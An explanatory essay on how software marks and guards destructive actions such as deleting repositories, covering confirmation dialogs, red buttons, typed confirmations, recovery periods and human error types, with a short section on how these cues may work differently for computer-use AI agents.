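# How Interfaces Mark Destructive Actions, and Where the Marks Fail People and AI Agents

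## What destructive actions are and how software guards them

A destructive action is a command that removes or overwrites something its owner may want back, such as deleting a project or saving a new file over an old one. Software usually marks or guards such commands. It may color the button red, open a window that requests approval, require the user to type a name, or keep the data in a bin for a month before destroying it. Interface designers developed these conventions for human users, who make errors when they are hurried, distracted or used to the task, but AI systems now operate the same screens by clicking and typing.

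Many commands, such as sending an email or publishing a post, destroy nothing but are still hard to undo. In *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces*, the developer Victor Ponamarev describes another example from his own banking app, where one tap on a yellow button marked "Get Money" signs the documents and takes out a loan. Designers guard these commands much as they guard deletions, so evidence about one is often relevant to the other.

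Other commands look like deletions but do little harm. Taking a label off a task doesn't delete the label, and anyone can put it back. *Delete*, a page in the design rules of the code-hosting company GitHub, reserves the word "Delete" for permanent destruction and prescribes "Remove" when the thing still exists elsewhere.

Design guidelines generally match a command's protection to the harm a mistake would do. Cloudscape Design System's *Delete patterns* (2020), the guidance Amazon Web Services publishes for cloud software, recommends no confirmation for deleting something that the user can quickly recreate and no running system depends on. It recommends a simple confirmation window for things that take longer to replace, and a typed confirmation when a deletion might break other running systems. Replacement time includes startup, which can take hours even when requesting the resource takes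 a minute. IBM's equivalent, Carbon Design System's *Remove*, grades deletions by whether the user can reverse them and how much would be lost. For the most serious deletions, it also requires a typed confirmation, in which the user enters the name of the item.

### Cues and forced steps

In 1989 the computing press reported that Exxon had dismissed an operator in Houston for erasing computer copies of thousands of documents, some of them possibly important to the inquiry into the Alaskan oil spill. The operator replied that none of the tapes had carried a "Do Not Destroy" label. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought the reports gave too little detail to settle what had happened, but he argued that a system designed with human operators in mind would not have let the tapes' survival depend on a label.

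A label of that sort is a warning cue, a mark that informs the user but does not stop the action. Red colour, a warning icon and the word "permanently" are also cues. A forced step is something the user must do or wait for before the action can run. In some modern cars, for example, the engine will not start until the fuel cap is back on, so the driver cannot pull away with the nozzle still in the car.

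Wan and Bolton open *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* with the example of the fuel cap, and call constraints of this kind hard forcing functions. Soft forcing functions, which include warning signs and better displays, inform people of a constraint but leave them free to ignore it. Hard constraints are generally more reliable, but they may also block the improvised actions that people often use to rescue an unforeseen situation. Wan and Bolton therefore recommend the least restrictive constraint that still prevents the error, with as many cues around it as the designer likes.

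A confirmation dialog, the window that asks the user to approve or cancel a requested action, combines a forced step with a cue. The click is the forced step, because the command will not run without it. The text above the buttons is only a cue, and the software cannot detect whether anyone read it. A typed confirmation requires the user to enter a given word, or the name of the thing to be deleted, before the final button works. In Wan and Bolton's terms, this is an interlock, a constraint that permits actions only in a set order.

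With two-step deletion, the first command only hides the item or moves it elsewhere, as a desktop computer's bin does. The software destroys it only after a second command or a set time. This can help a user who didn't notice a mistake when giving the command, as long as somebody notices it before the item is destroyed.

### Slips and mistakes

These guards are supposed to catch two kinds of error. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) distinguishes slips, which are errors in carrying out a correct intention, from mistakes, which are errors in forming the intention. A person who makes a mistake does exactly what they meant to do, but their intention rested on a false belief.

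Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, illustrates a slip with his own drive home. He means to stop at the fish store, but the route is almost the same as his usual one, his mind is elsewhere at the turning, and he arrives home without fish. If he had driven to the store as planned and found it shut, having wrongly believed that it was open on Mondays, the error would have been a mistake rather than a slip.

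MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, the notes to a course on interface design, says that slips often come from inattention during a well-practised routine and are therefore more common among experts. It puts the chance of error at each step of a learned procedure at typically 1 to 5 per cent. The notes cite no study for this figure, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb, but even a 1 per cent error rate would matter to someone who deletes things all day.

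The damage a slip does depends largely on the circumstances. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, compares switching on the kettle instead of the toaster, which is mildly embarrassing, with working a control wrongly in a nuclear power plant, as an operator did at Chernobyl. The same absent-mindedness can cause both. Software often places harmless and destructive commands side by side. On GitLab, another code-hosting site, the menu for copying a project's identification number also contains the command to delete the project, according to GitLab's *Manage projects*.

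A guard that makes the user look again has a fair chance of catching a slip, because the user still has the right intention and can compare it with what the screen shows. Looking again doesn't help with a mistake unless the screen also shows the fact that the user has wrong.

### Deleting a project, step by step

GitHub's procedure for deleting a repository, which stores a project's files and their history, combines nearly all of these guards. Suppose a developer has a repository called "billing", which her company depends on, and an old trial copy called "billing-test", which she wants to delete.

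She must have the authority to delete the repository. GitHub restricts the command to people with administrator permissions for the repository and owners of the organisation it belongs to, and an organisation's policy can withhold it even from them (*Deleting a repository*). The software can check this from her login alone, which identifies her but doesn't show what she intends to do.

She opens the repository's settings and scrolls down to a region headed "Danger Zone", where a red button is labeled "Delete this repository". So far she has seen only cues, and the software does not check whether she has noticed them. She has to notice that this part of the page differs from the rest and, above all, which repository's settings she has opened, because the page for "billing" has the same layout and red button.

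The button leads to a sequence of confirmations. She clicks "I want to delete this repository" and then, after a set of warnings, "I have read and understand these effects". Deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, which are copies people have made to work on the project separately, but forks of a public repository survive. Deletion also permanently removes the team permissions she has set up. The software receives only her two clicks, which would be the same if she had read none of the warnings.

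Next she must type the repository's name, which GitHub says is to verify that she is deleting the correct one. In the Carbon Design System's guidelines for this kind of box, the "Delete" button becomes active only when the text matches the name exactly. Vercel's *Destructive Action Modal*, a guide for the web-hosting company's interface, adds that the Enter key does nothing until then, so pressing it out of habit cannot run the command.

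Only at this step does the software compare what the user enters about her target with its own record. Suppose she means to delete "billing-test" but has opened "billing" by mistake. If she types "billing-test", the names differ and the deletion cannot go ahead. If she copies the name shown on the page, the names match, and one more click on "Delete this repository" removes the project her company depends on. Or suppose she has opened the right page but doesn't realize that a colleague still runs nightly checks on the trial copy. She types the correct name, and the check doesn't catch her mistake.

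After that, according to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, she has 90 days to recover the repository from a list in her settings, though it can take up to an hour to appear there. If it belonged to a network of forks in which other copies still exist, she has to contact GitHub's support staff instead. Restoring the repository does not bring back its team permissions. Although the software can check the date and the state of the forks, a person still has to notice in time that something is missing.

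GitHub's instructions for deleting a repository are confusing about what can be undone. They include the sentence "This action cannot be undone" and, a few lines later, a statement that users can restore some repositories within 90 days. The first sentence follows a warning about team permissions, which are permanently lost, so the two statements don't conflict. But a reader could easily think the first one refers to the repository.

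GitLab gives project owners time to reverse a deletion. After a user chooses "Delete", types the project's name and clicks "Yes, delete project", the project enters a pending state in which people can still view its contents but cannot add to them. GitLab.com, the company's hosted service, permanently deletes the project after 30 days unless an owner restores it first. GitLab (2025) lengthened this period from 7 days and extended the pending state to free-tier users, who previously had little or no way to recover something they deleted by accident.

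An owner can choose "Delete permanently" before those 30 days end. The dialog requires the same name and has the same words on its button, so the user takes the same steps for a recoverable deletion and a final one. In its design rules, GitHub advises reserving typed names for irreversible actions with wide effects, so that the extra effort remains meaningful. By that standard, it is also doubtful that deleting a GitHub repository should require a typed name, since owners can presumably restore most repositories for three months.

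### When the operator is a machine

A computer-use agent is an AI system that works towards a user's goal by clicking and typing in software through its screen. A program captures the screen as a picture, a text description of its elements or both, and passes this to an AI model with the user's instructions and usually a record of earlier steps. The model chooses the next action, such as clicking at a certain position or typing some text. The program carries out the action and captures the screen again. This loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished, gives up or sends the user a question. When a confirmation dialog appears, the model chooses an action in response, as it does for any other screen.

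An agent given the developer's task would go through the same stages and could go wrong at the same points. It might open "billing" instead of "billing-test", or open the right repository without knowing that a colleague still uses it. The website would receive clicks and keystrokes much like the developer's.

These marks were designed around human attention and habit, so they may not protect as well when the operator is an AI agent. Red is meant to catch a wandering eye, and it is not obvious that colour affects a model's choice of action in a comparable way. Having to type the project's name interrupts a sequence that a practised user would otherwise complete without thinking; GitHub appears in MIT's notes alongside advice to find ways of making users stop and think. For an agent, copying a name from the screen into a box is an ordinary step, so the pause that typing was meant to create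 may never occur. However, an agent may also lack the human habit of skipping familiar warnings unread. The period for restoring a project depends least on the operator's attention, since it runs whoever gave the command, but when an agent did the deleting, the person who would miss the project may not know it is gone.

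## Red buttons, wording and placement

Most design guidelines recommend giving a destructive button a warning colour, a label that names the action, and some distance from everyday commands. They agree much less on how strong the colour should be, and they contradict one another on what pressing Enter should do.

### What the button should say

The most widely supported rule is to name the action on the button. Apple's *Alerts*, its guidance on pop-up messages, explains that "OK" can be ambiguous. Someone who has just asked to erase a disk could read it as "yes, go ahead" or as "I now understand what that would have done", while "Erase" has only the first meaning. GitHub also bars "Yes" and "Confirm", with an exception for typed confirmations, where the button may use a deliberately long phrase such as "I understand, delete this project".

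Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a guide written for Windows 7 and still online, advises against repeating the command on the confirmation button. It says that people who choose Uninstall and then see a button labelled "Uninstall" will click it without thinking and miss any reason the window gave for stopping. It suggests "Uninstall anyway", where "anyway" hints at a reason not to, or plain Yes and No buttons, which force people to read the question. Microsoft's current guidance for Windows apps, *Dialog controls*, favours specific labels because people understand them faster.

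The two guides differ on whether a fast answer is good. "Uninstall anyway" looks like the best compromise, since it slows the user a little and still names the action. A Yes button helps only if the user reads the question, because its label doesn't name the action.

Guidelines also differ on how much detail to include. Carbon Design System's *Button* recommends a verb and a noun, except for common commands such as "Delete", while GitHub recommends "Delete repository" so that the label makes sense out of context. Elastic's *Confirmation prompts* suggests adding the number of items affected where there is room. A button marked "Delete 3 projects" would alert someone who thought they had ticked one box. Microsoft's older guide puts the full names of the items in the main question. Elastic lists them in the text below the title instead, because users can give things very long names.

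Safety engineers have a stricter vocabulary for warnings. In the American standard for product safety labels, ANSI Z535.4, "Danger" (red) marks a hazard that will kill or seriously injure anyone who doesn't avoid it. "Warning" (orange) marks one that could do so, and "Caution" (yellow) marks one that could cause minor or moderate injury. "Notice" (blue) covers matters unrelated to injury, such as property damage. Losing a code repository would normally rate a "Notice" under this standard, but GitHub puts the delete command under the heading "Danger Zone". In its older guide, Microsoft tells designers to leave "warning" and "caution" out of the text and show an icon instead.

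### Where the button should go

Microsoft's older guide also recommends separating destructive commands from others. This guards against slips, since someone used to clicking "Duplicate" in a menu can easily click one row too low. On touchscreens, Apple asks for buttons at least 44 points high and wide, with enough space around each to tell it from its neighbours. GitHub keeps its danger zone for high-impact deletions and leaves minor ones in ordinary menus. Ponamarev also recommends putting only critical actions in a danger zone.

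Apple's *Action sheets* seems to give the opposite advice. An action sheet is a list of choices that appears after the user does something, such as cancelling a half-written email, and Apple puts the destructive choice at the top, where people are most likely to notice it. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because distance protects people reaching for another command, whereas a person looking at an action sheet has to choose between deleting the draft and keeping it, and needs to see which is which.

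Windows and Apple conflict on the order of buttons within a dialog. On Windows, the button that carries out the action goes on the left and the safe one on the right. Apple typically puts Cancel on the left and the most likely choice on the right. A Windows user who is used to cancelling by clicking the rightmost button may therefore accidentally delete something on a Mac.

### What Enter should do

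When a dialog opens, one button may have keyboard focus, so that pressing Enter activates it. GitHub's *ConfirmationDialog* focuses Cancel if the action is dangerous and the confirming button otherwise. Carbon Design System's *Modal* does the same for destructive dialogs, and Microsoft's older guide made the safe choice the default for risky actions. A user who presses Enter out of habit then loses nothing but has to give the command again.

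An earlier version of Apple's *Alerts* gave similar advice, suggesting that designers make Cancel the default so that people would have to choose the deletion intentionally. The current version advises against this, and recommends having no default button if designers want people to read the message. Current Windows dialogs also have no default unless the developer sets one. Having no default is arguably safer than defaulting to Cancel, because someone who presses Enter and walks away may believe that a file of customer records is gone when it is still there.

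Apple makes an exception for deletions that the user deliberately chose. When someone selects Empty Trash, the confirming button has no destructive styling and the Return key triggers it, for convenience. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's advice, on its page about buttons, never to make a destructive button the default, even if it is the most likely choice, because people sometimes press a prominent button without reading it. The exception also depends on the choice being deliberate, but the software can detect only that someone selected the command, possibly by mistake.

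The default button makes little difference to people who use the mouse, because they can click Delete just as quickly when the focus is on Cancel.

### How red, and when

Red Hat, which makes business software, makes its danger button more prominent than its other buttons. Carbon has three styles of danger button. The solid red one is for deletions that are the main step in a task, and the two fainter ones are for deletions that are one option among several. The Government of Alberta's *Confirm a destructive action* uses a less prominent button with a bin icon for the first click and the danger button for the confirmation. Apple currently reserves the destructive style for actions that people did not deliberately choose. Cloudscape Design System's *Delete with additional confirmation* (2020), the pattern for Amazon's most serious deletions, prescribes no red button and relies on a warning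 box and a word the user must type.

A solid red button combines two cues with opposite meanings. The red is a warning, but designers also use a solid fill to show people which button to press, and Apple recommends a solid fill for the most likely action on the screen. The 2018 review *How to design browser security and privacy alerts* discusses an alternative called "opinionated design", which gives the correct response the more visually appealing button, for example one that contrasts strongly with the background. For deletion, this would often mean a bold Cancel button and a fainter Delete button.

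### Why designers expect red to work

People see red on stop lights and hazard signs all their lives, and they seem to associate it with danger automatically. Pravossoudovitch, Cury and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Is red the colour of danger?* According to *In Colore Veritas?*, participants sorted words such as "threat" and "shelter", shown in red, green or grey, into danger words and safety words. They sorted danger words fastest in red and safety words fastest in green. In a second experiment, which used symbols, the link between red and danger was again strong, but green had no effect.

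People may recognise danger faster without becoming more careful. Gnambs, Appel and Oeberst (2015) tested whether red changes the risks people choose in *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*. They gave 383 German students eight choices between gambles, such as a 20 per cent chance of €4,000 or a 25 per cent chance of €3,000. The questionnaire's headline was red for about half the students and grey for the others. In the four choices where both options were uncertain, students who saw red picked the riskier one 2.02 times on average, compared with 2.25 times for those who saw grey, which is a small effect (d = 0.21). In the other four choices, one option was a guaranteed gain, and the colour made no detectable difference (1.08 against 1.03).

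In their second experiment, 144 students each pumped up 30 balloons on a screen, half red and half blue. Each pump earned points, but if a balloon burst, the student lost the points from that balloon. Students burst an average of 5.74 red balloons and 6.13 blue ones. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which detects an effect only in the predicted direction.

These results are not very encouraging for red delete buttons. A dialog with a Cancel button always offers an option with a certain outcome, keeping the data, and red had no effect when the students had such an option. The comparison is loose, though, because the red headline was decoration, while a red button marks the action that the designer wants people to think about.

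Red can also attract people. *Simon Says* (2024) found that participants accepted red notifications more often than those in other colours, even though all of them preferred red for emergencies. Notifications are meant to prompt a response, so red's link with urgency may have made people more willing to tap. *The Color Red Is Implicitly Associated With Social Status* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) found across seven experiments with 357 people that they also connect red with high-status logos. The meaning of red seems to depend heavily on what it is attached to. It probably helps people notice a delete button and recognise its type, but there is much less reason to think that it deters them from clicking.

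### When people cannot rely on the colour

Of the 383 students Gnambs and colleagues recruited, 16 (about 4 per cent) failed a colour-vision test. Women made up 72 per cent of the sample, and red-green colour blindness is much more common in men, affecting roughly one in twelve men of European ancestry. GitLab reviewed its interface and found that placing its orange and green buttons together caused problems for colour-blind users (*Add Confirm button variant*).

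Criterion 1.4.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for making websites usable by disabled people, prohibits using colour alone to give information, show what an action is, ask for a response or distinguish one element from another. A red button labelled "Delete project" passes, because someone who sees the red as brown can still read the label. A settings page that lists twelve commands fails if red text is the only thing that distinguishes the irreversible ones.

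Because some people can't distinguish the colour, designers usually repeat the warning in another form. GitHub pairs its danger colour with a clear text label, and Ponamarev recommends an icon, which colour-blind people will notice even if it looks grey to them. Screen readers can also read a text label aloud to blind people, and AI agents can read it when they use a description of the page instead of looking at it.

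Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, avoids relying on red in its guidance, *Destructive actions*. Besides accessibility, its reasons are that red means different things in different cultures, colour is ambiguous without words, and designs must still work in dark mode or with a customer's own palette. The cultural reason may be weaker than the others, at least for some countries, because Wu and colleagues found the same link between red and status in Britain and China.

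A red brand colour can make destructive buttons harder to recognise. SSW, a software consultancy, tells its developers to make delete buttons red, but under certain conditions it lets companies whose main brand colour is red use it for positive or neutral actions too. In such an app, "Save" and "Delete" may both be red, and users have to tell them apart by wording, icon or position.

### Missing marks and false marks

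A mark is missing when a consequential command looks ordinary, like the yellow "Get Money" button that took out a loan in Ponamarev's banking app, and false when a harmless command looks dangerous.

A mark can be missing even when the developer has labeled the risk correctly. Mac developers can classify an alert as informational, warning or critical, but according to Apple's *NSAlert.Style*, the first two currently look the same. If a developer chooses "warning" in the code, the user still sees what looks like an ordinary informational message.

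In *Declarative Action*, a post on a forum for customers of ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software, a user says the confirmation window colours the go-ahead button red by default and asks how to make Cancel red instead. The default puts a false mark on harmless actions that use this window. Making Cancel red would be worse for deletions, since it would put the danger colour on the only safe button.

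A single missing mark can do someone serious harm, such as losing them a project or leaving them with an unwanted loan. A false mark makes people hesitate for a moment each time and makes the true marks less informative. If someone sees twenty red buttons a day and only one destroys anything, ignoring the colour is the right response nineteen times out of twenty. Microsoft admitted in its guidance on warnings that "We overwarn in Microsoft Windows programs", and Apple cautions that frequent use of the warning triangle diminishes its significance. People also respond less to a mark the more often they see it, even when it is accurate.

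These two problems suggest that designers should mark few commands, but always mark the irreversible ones. GitLab's *Button color, meaning, and accessibility* proposes roughly this, restricting danger buttons to potentially destructive or negative actions that people cannot reverse. It excludes closing an issue (a record of a bug or task), because anyone who closes one by mistake can reopen it.

### One dialog before and after

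Suppose a shop manager keeps two projects in a planning app, "Catalogue 2026", which is finished, and "Catalogue 2027", which her staff are working on. She wants to delete the finished one, but she opens the menu on the wrong row and chooses Delete. The table shows the dialog a poorly designed app might show her, and a corrected version.

| Part of the dialog | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Are you sure? | Delete project? |
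| Text | This action cannot be undone. | This will permanently delete "Catalogue 2027", including 48 tasks and 12 files. You can't recover them. |
| Button that deletes | "OK" in solid blue | "Delete project" in solid red |
| Button that cancels | "Cancel" in red | "Cancel" in grey |
| Effect of pressing Enter | Deletes the project | Closes the dialog and deletes nothing |

The first version fails to mark "OK" as destructive and falsely marks "Cancel" as destructive. If the manager presses Enter out of habit, she loses the current catalogue. Reading the window carefully wouldn't help her much either, because it doesn't show which project she has selected.

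In the corrected version, pressing Enter does no harm. To delete the project with the mouse, she has to click a red button labelled "Delete project", and the year in the text can help her catch the mistake first. It can help a colour-blind colleague too, since the label and the text don't depend on the red. But if she clicks the button without reading, the project is still deleted.

Under Apple's current guidance, the window would have no default button, so pressing Enter would leave it open instead of cancelling. The Delete button would also not be red, because she had chosen Delete herself, though for the wrong project.

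The new text may also help if she opened "Catalogue 2026" as intended but wrongly believed that the shop's product photos were stored somewhere else. The mention of 12 files might prompt her to check what they are, whereas a red button or a better label wouldn't show that there were any files to check.

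## Confirmation dialogs and the errors they catch

A confirmation dialog works only if the user notices the error, and people notice some errors much more easily than others. Norman and Reason, who together developed the distinction between slips and mistakes, also sorted slips by cause. Their categories help predict which errors a dialog will catch.

### Four kinds of slip

For his 1981 paper, Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, including 200 he collected himself and others from Reason's work and reports of pilots' errors. He warned that such collections can't show how common each kind of slip is, because people choose which errors to write down.

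In a capture slip, a familiar habit takes over from the intended action. The two usually begin with the same steps, and when they diverge, the person carries on with the habit. Reason recorded someone who meant to get the car out, but stopped in the back porch and put on gardening boots and a jacket. He wrote that such habits "possess the power to lure us into unwitting action", especially if the person has performed them often or recently. Suppose a support worker clears her junk folder every morning by selecting each message and pressing Delete. One day she opens the folder to rescue a customer's order, but selects it and presses Delete out of habit.

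In a description slip, a person performs the right action on the wrong object. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman describes a former student who came home from jogging and threw his sweaty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in another room. Norman attributes the slip to the student's vague mental description of the target, since "a large enough container" fits both the toilet and the basket. In the same way, an accountant who wants to delete the folder of a former client, Hale Ltd, might click on Hall Ltd in the row below.

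MIT's course notes also use the term for confusing two similar commands. Their example is Outlook 2003, which put "Remove" next to "Save As" in the email attachment menu, although Undo could not restore a removed attachment.

Mode errors happen when a control does different things in different states and the user has the wrong state in mind. Norman's 1981 paper describes an experimental text editor in which letters were sometimes text and sometimes commands. Someone who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo it. File managers have a milder version, in which the Delete key removes one letter while the user is renaming a file, but removes the file itself if she only thinks she is renaming it.

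In a memory lapse, a person forgets a step or what they were trying to do. One of Reason's subjects poured a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of tea they had just made. Norman says interruptions are the immediate cause of most lapses. Suppose an office manager plans to copy the signed contracts out of a folder and then delete the folder. The phone rings before she has copied them, and when she returns, she deletes the folder with the contracts still inside.

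Real errors often have several causes. On April Fool's Day in 2016, Google replaced Gmail's "Send and Archive" button with a joke button called "Mic Drop", and later had to apologise. MIT's notes suggest that some people confused "Mic Drop" with the ordinary reply button beside it, while others clicked where "Send and Archive" had always been.

### What happens when the dialog opens

When a user gives a delete command, the software opens a confirmation dialog before carrying it out. To catch an error, she has to notice the dialog, read enough of it to see that the command isn't what she wanted, and choose Cancel. If she confirms instead, the deletion goes ahead.

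Confirmation dialogs most easily catch errors in which the user did not mean to delete or close anything, because the dialog comes as a surprise. Norman describes trying to type a capital W but pressing Command instead of Shift, and Command-W is the shortcut for closing a window. He expects a letter and gets a dialog, so he realises at once that he has pressed the wrong key. A dialog catches a stray click on a delete button in the same way. It also catches the mode error in the file manager, since someone correcting the spelling of a file's name does not expect a question about deleting the file.

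A dialog gives much less protection when the user did want to delete something. Norman, who sometimes has as many as forty windows open, describes deciding to close a page of temporary notes without saving. He is looking at the notes, but the computer applies the command to the window he last worked in, which contains his chapter. A dialog appears, as he expected, so he doesn't read it and tells the computer not to save. Norman classifies forgetting which window was active as a slip, specifically a memory lapse, and deciding to accept the dialog unread as a mistake.

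The accountant who clicked on Hall Ltd is in a similar position. She expects a window asking about a client's folder, so seeing one doesn't alert her to her mistake. She can still catch it if the dialog shows the client's name and she reads it.

The user may miss the error even if she thinks about her answer. Norman (1981) argues that people detect a slip by comparing what they did with what they intended, and that the comparison fails if the intention was badly specified. His example is a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror on the right side of the van, but said "window". The confused passenger kept asking what the driver wanted, and the driver kept repeating the request for the window. Each time, the driver presumably checked that the word had come out properly, not whether it was the right word. A confirmation dialog likewise prompts the user to repeat her request, and she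 may repeat the error too.

Confirmation dialogs also tend not to catch memory lapses. The office manager who forgot to copy the contracts has selected the folder she means to delete, so "Delete this folder?" does not remind her of the missing step, though "Delete this folder and the 14 contracts in it?" might do so.

Whether a confirmation dialog catches the capture slip in the junk folder depends on how often the email program shows one. If it seldom does, the dialog surprises the support worker, and she will probably keep the customer's order. But if the dialog appears every time, her morning routine is to select a message, press Delete and press Enter, so the habit that made her delete the order also makes her confirm the deletion. MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), an earlier version of the course notes, describes expert users learning to press Delete and then OK without reading or thinking,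 at which point the dialog only slows them down. The notes therefore recommend that designers avoid common sequences of actions that begin in the same way.

People can also slip while answering a dialog. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), an excerpt from a book on the psychology of interfaces, describes someone who clicks Yes out of habit and closes a document without saving it. The original command was correct, and the user lost work only because of the answer.

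It might seem that any pause should reduce errors. According to MIT's notes, people making a skilled choice become more accurate as they take longer, in a regular way:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the probability of choosing correctly, t is the time taken, and a and b depend on the person and the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of being right, so each extra ln(2)/b of time doubles those odds. Someone who picks the right row 99 times in 100 has odds of 99 to 1, and doubling them to 198 to 1 roughly halves her errors. But the equation is about time spent choosing. A dialog adds time after she has chosen, and she may spend it moving the pointer to OK.

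Mistakes are harder still to catch, and Norman calls warning messages "surprisingly ineffective" against them. If the accountant believes that Hale Ltd has closed its account when it has only changed its name, she will approve "Delete Hale Ltd?" even after reading it carefully. She might stop if the dialog showed that the client paid an invoice yesterday.

MIT's notes estimate, without citing a study, that slips and lapses make up about 60 per cent of all errors, with the caveat that the figure depends heavily on context. If the estimate is roughly right, a dialog that caught every slip would still miss a large share of errors.

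People find many errors only after the action. In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Abigail Sellen examined nearly 600 slips and mistakes that people had recorded in diaries, and classified how they noticed them. Sometimes they noticed the action itself going wrong, sometimes its outcome, and sometimes a constraint stopped them from continuing. A confirmation dialog makes users judge the action before they can see its outcome. It also constrains them very little, because the button works even if they have selected the wrong folder.

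### Asking at a better moment, with better words

Norman calls requests for confirmation "ill-timed" because people who have just asked for something are usually certain that they want it. Microsoft likewise argues in its Windows 7 guide that users of course want to proceed, unless they clicked or pressed something by accident. They have already decided and are thinking about what to do next.

Norman illustrates this with a joke. A person tells a computer to delete "my most important file", and the computer repeats the name and asks whether to go ahead. The person confirms twice, the second time impatiently, and regrets it only when the computer reports that the file is gone.

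He explains that people concentrate on the action rather than the object they are acting on. "Are you sure?" makes this worse because it directs the user back to the action, which she does not doubt. Naming the object gives her something to check that she may not have considered. However, the computer in the joke did name the file, so a name in the middle of a sentence is not always enough. Norman recommends displaying both the action and the object prominently. He also suggests changing the object's appearance, for example by enlarging it or altering its colour. If the row for Hall Ltd lit up while the dialog was open, the accountant could notice her error without reading the dialog.

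A name also helps only if it conflicts with what the user has in mind. If the accountant is thinking of "that old client beginning with H", both Hale and Hall fit. Other details may distinguish them better. If the dialog shows that the folder holds 212 files, the latest edited this morning, the accountant has reason to doubt that it belongs to a client who left two years ago.

Elastic suggests including item counts on buttons. These counts are most useful when a list of names would not reveal the problem, such as when someone means to delete three files but has pressed the shortcut for selecting everything.

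Microsoft's guide shows how much the information in a dialog can matter when someone copies a file into a folder that already has one with the same name. In Windows XP, users had to answer Yes or No to replacing the existing file. They probably wanted to keep the newer version most often, but they had to compare the dates and then work out which button would keep it. The sizes were rounded, so users couldn't tell whether the two files were identical, and the icons showed which program opened the files rather than what was in them. Windows Vista gave more information and added an option to keep both files, so users who were unsure didn't have to choose between them.

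The same guide criticises a security message in Internet Explorer that discouraged people from opening a page without properly explaining the danger. Microsoft concludes that users could not answer it intelligently and would probably continue anyway, but feel bad about it.

Nielsen Norman Group, the usability consultancy that Norman co-founded, gives similar advice in *Confirmation dialog*. Designers should replace "Are you sure you want to do this?" with an explanation of the action that would help the user recognise a mistake. The buttons should describe both outcomes, such as "Delete file" and "Keep file". "Keep file" is arguably clearer than "Cancel", which leaves the user to work out what she is cancelling.

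Most of this advice rests on reasoning and examples. Norman supports his account with a joke and his own working habits. He offers no trial comparing people who saw "Are you sure?" with people who saw the name of the file, but the reasoning is still fairly convincing.

### When a dialog is worth the interruption

Nielsen Norman Group advises against confirmation dialogs for routine actions, because people who see too many stop paying attention to the question. Even when an action is serious enough for a dialog, the group recommends that designers do their best to offer an undo command as well, so that users can recover from major problems and feel less anxious.

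Microsoft considers a confirmation dialog useful if users are likely to choose each of the answers at least some of the time. If they give the same answer, say, 98 per cent of the time, Microsoft recommends removing the dialog, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters.

This test is too strict for severe losses. Suppose a dialog takes three seconds to answer, and one user in 500 cancels, saving four hours of work. Answering 500 dialogs would take 25 minutes in total, far less than the time saved. Yet 99.8 per cent of the answers would be the same, so a designer applying the test would remove the dialog. The calculation assumes that people keep noticing the one case in 500, and they may not if they see the dialog every day.

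Dialogs are therefore easiest to defend for actions that are both rare and severe. MIT's notes generally argue against confirmation and recommend undo, but they say that an operation that is very hard to reverse may deserve a dialog. Microsoft's guide also supports confirming an action that has significant consequences or that people can't easily undo. A user who deletes a company's account once in five years has no habit of clicking through the dialog, and a three-second delay matters very little to her. If the account can't be restored, the dialog is also her last chance to stop.

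However, people are usually novices at things they rarely do, and Norman says that novices are more likely to make mistakes than slips. The woman deleting the company's account is more likely to misunderstand what it includes than to delete it by accident. A dialog for a rare action therefore has to explain what the action will do, for example that closing the account also deletes the records of 40 employees. Microsoft's guide separately suggests a confirmation when an action has consequences that users might not be aware of.

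Software can also ask for confirmation only when a command looks unusual, which Norman calls a sensibility check. In his example, a customer wants to send $1,000 to Korea, which is 1,000,000 won at his approximate exchange rate, but she types 1,000,000 into the box for dollars. A bank that knows the normal size of her transfers could question the million-dollar payment and let her usual payments through. Similarly, an app could delete a few old drafts without a dialog but ask before deleting a folder that six colleagues edited this morning. People would see fewer dialogs and would have a reason to stop at each one. However, the software has to recognise what is unusual, and it may miss an important file that looks ordinary.

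### The false missile alert in Hawaii

A message to the public can't be taken back once people have read it, even though sending it destroys no data. On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. The alert told people to seek shelter and said it was not a drill. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the US communications regulator's investigation, the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems.

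The governor initially said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, according to Fortune's *FCC Chair Says Hawaii Lacked 'Reasonable Safeguards' to Prevent False Missile Alert* (2018). That would have been a slip, but the investigators found a different explanation.

According to preliminary findings that Wiley (2018) presented to the commission in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, the night supervisor decided to run an unannounced missile drill while the day shift was taking over. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the departing staff, and so was not in place to supervise it. At 8:05 a.m., the night supervisor telephoned the day shift's officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it departed from the agency's drill procedure and used the script for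 a real attack, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later reported, in a written statement, hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believing that the attack was real. At 8:07, this officer opened a menu containing both test and live alerts and selected a live one. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes". A minute later the officer's own phone sounded the alarm, which was the first sign in the room that the public had received the message.

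On this account, the officer sent the live alert intentionally, because they falsely believed a missile was approaching. In Norman's terms, this was a rule-based mistake, in which someone misreads a situation and follows a rule that would be correct for a different one. The rule here was to warn the public when a missile is approaching.

The evidence for this is good but not perfect. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said in January that investigators could not fully judge whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had known it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident. He noted, though, that the officer had correctly remembered the phrase "this is not a drill". The final report in April was more definite, stating that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile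 alert cites human error*.
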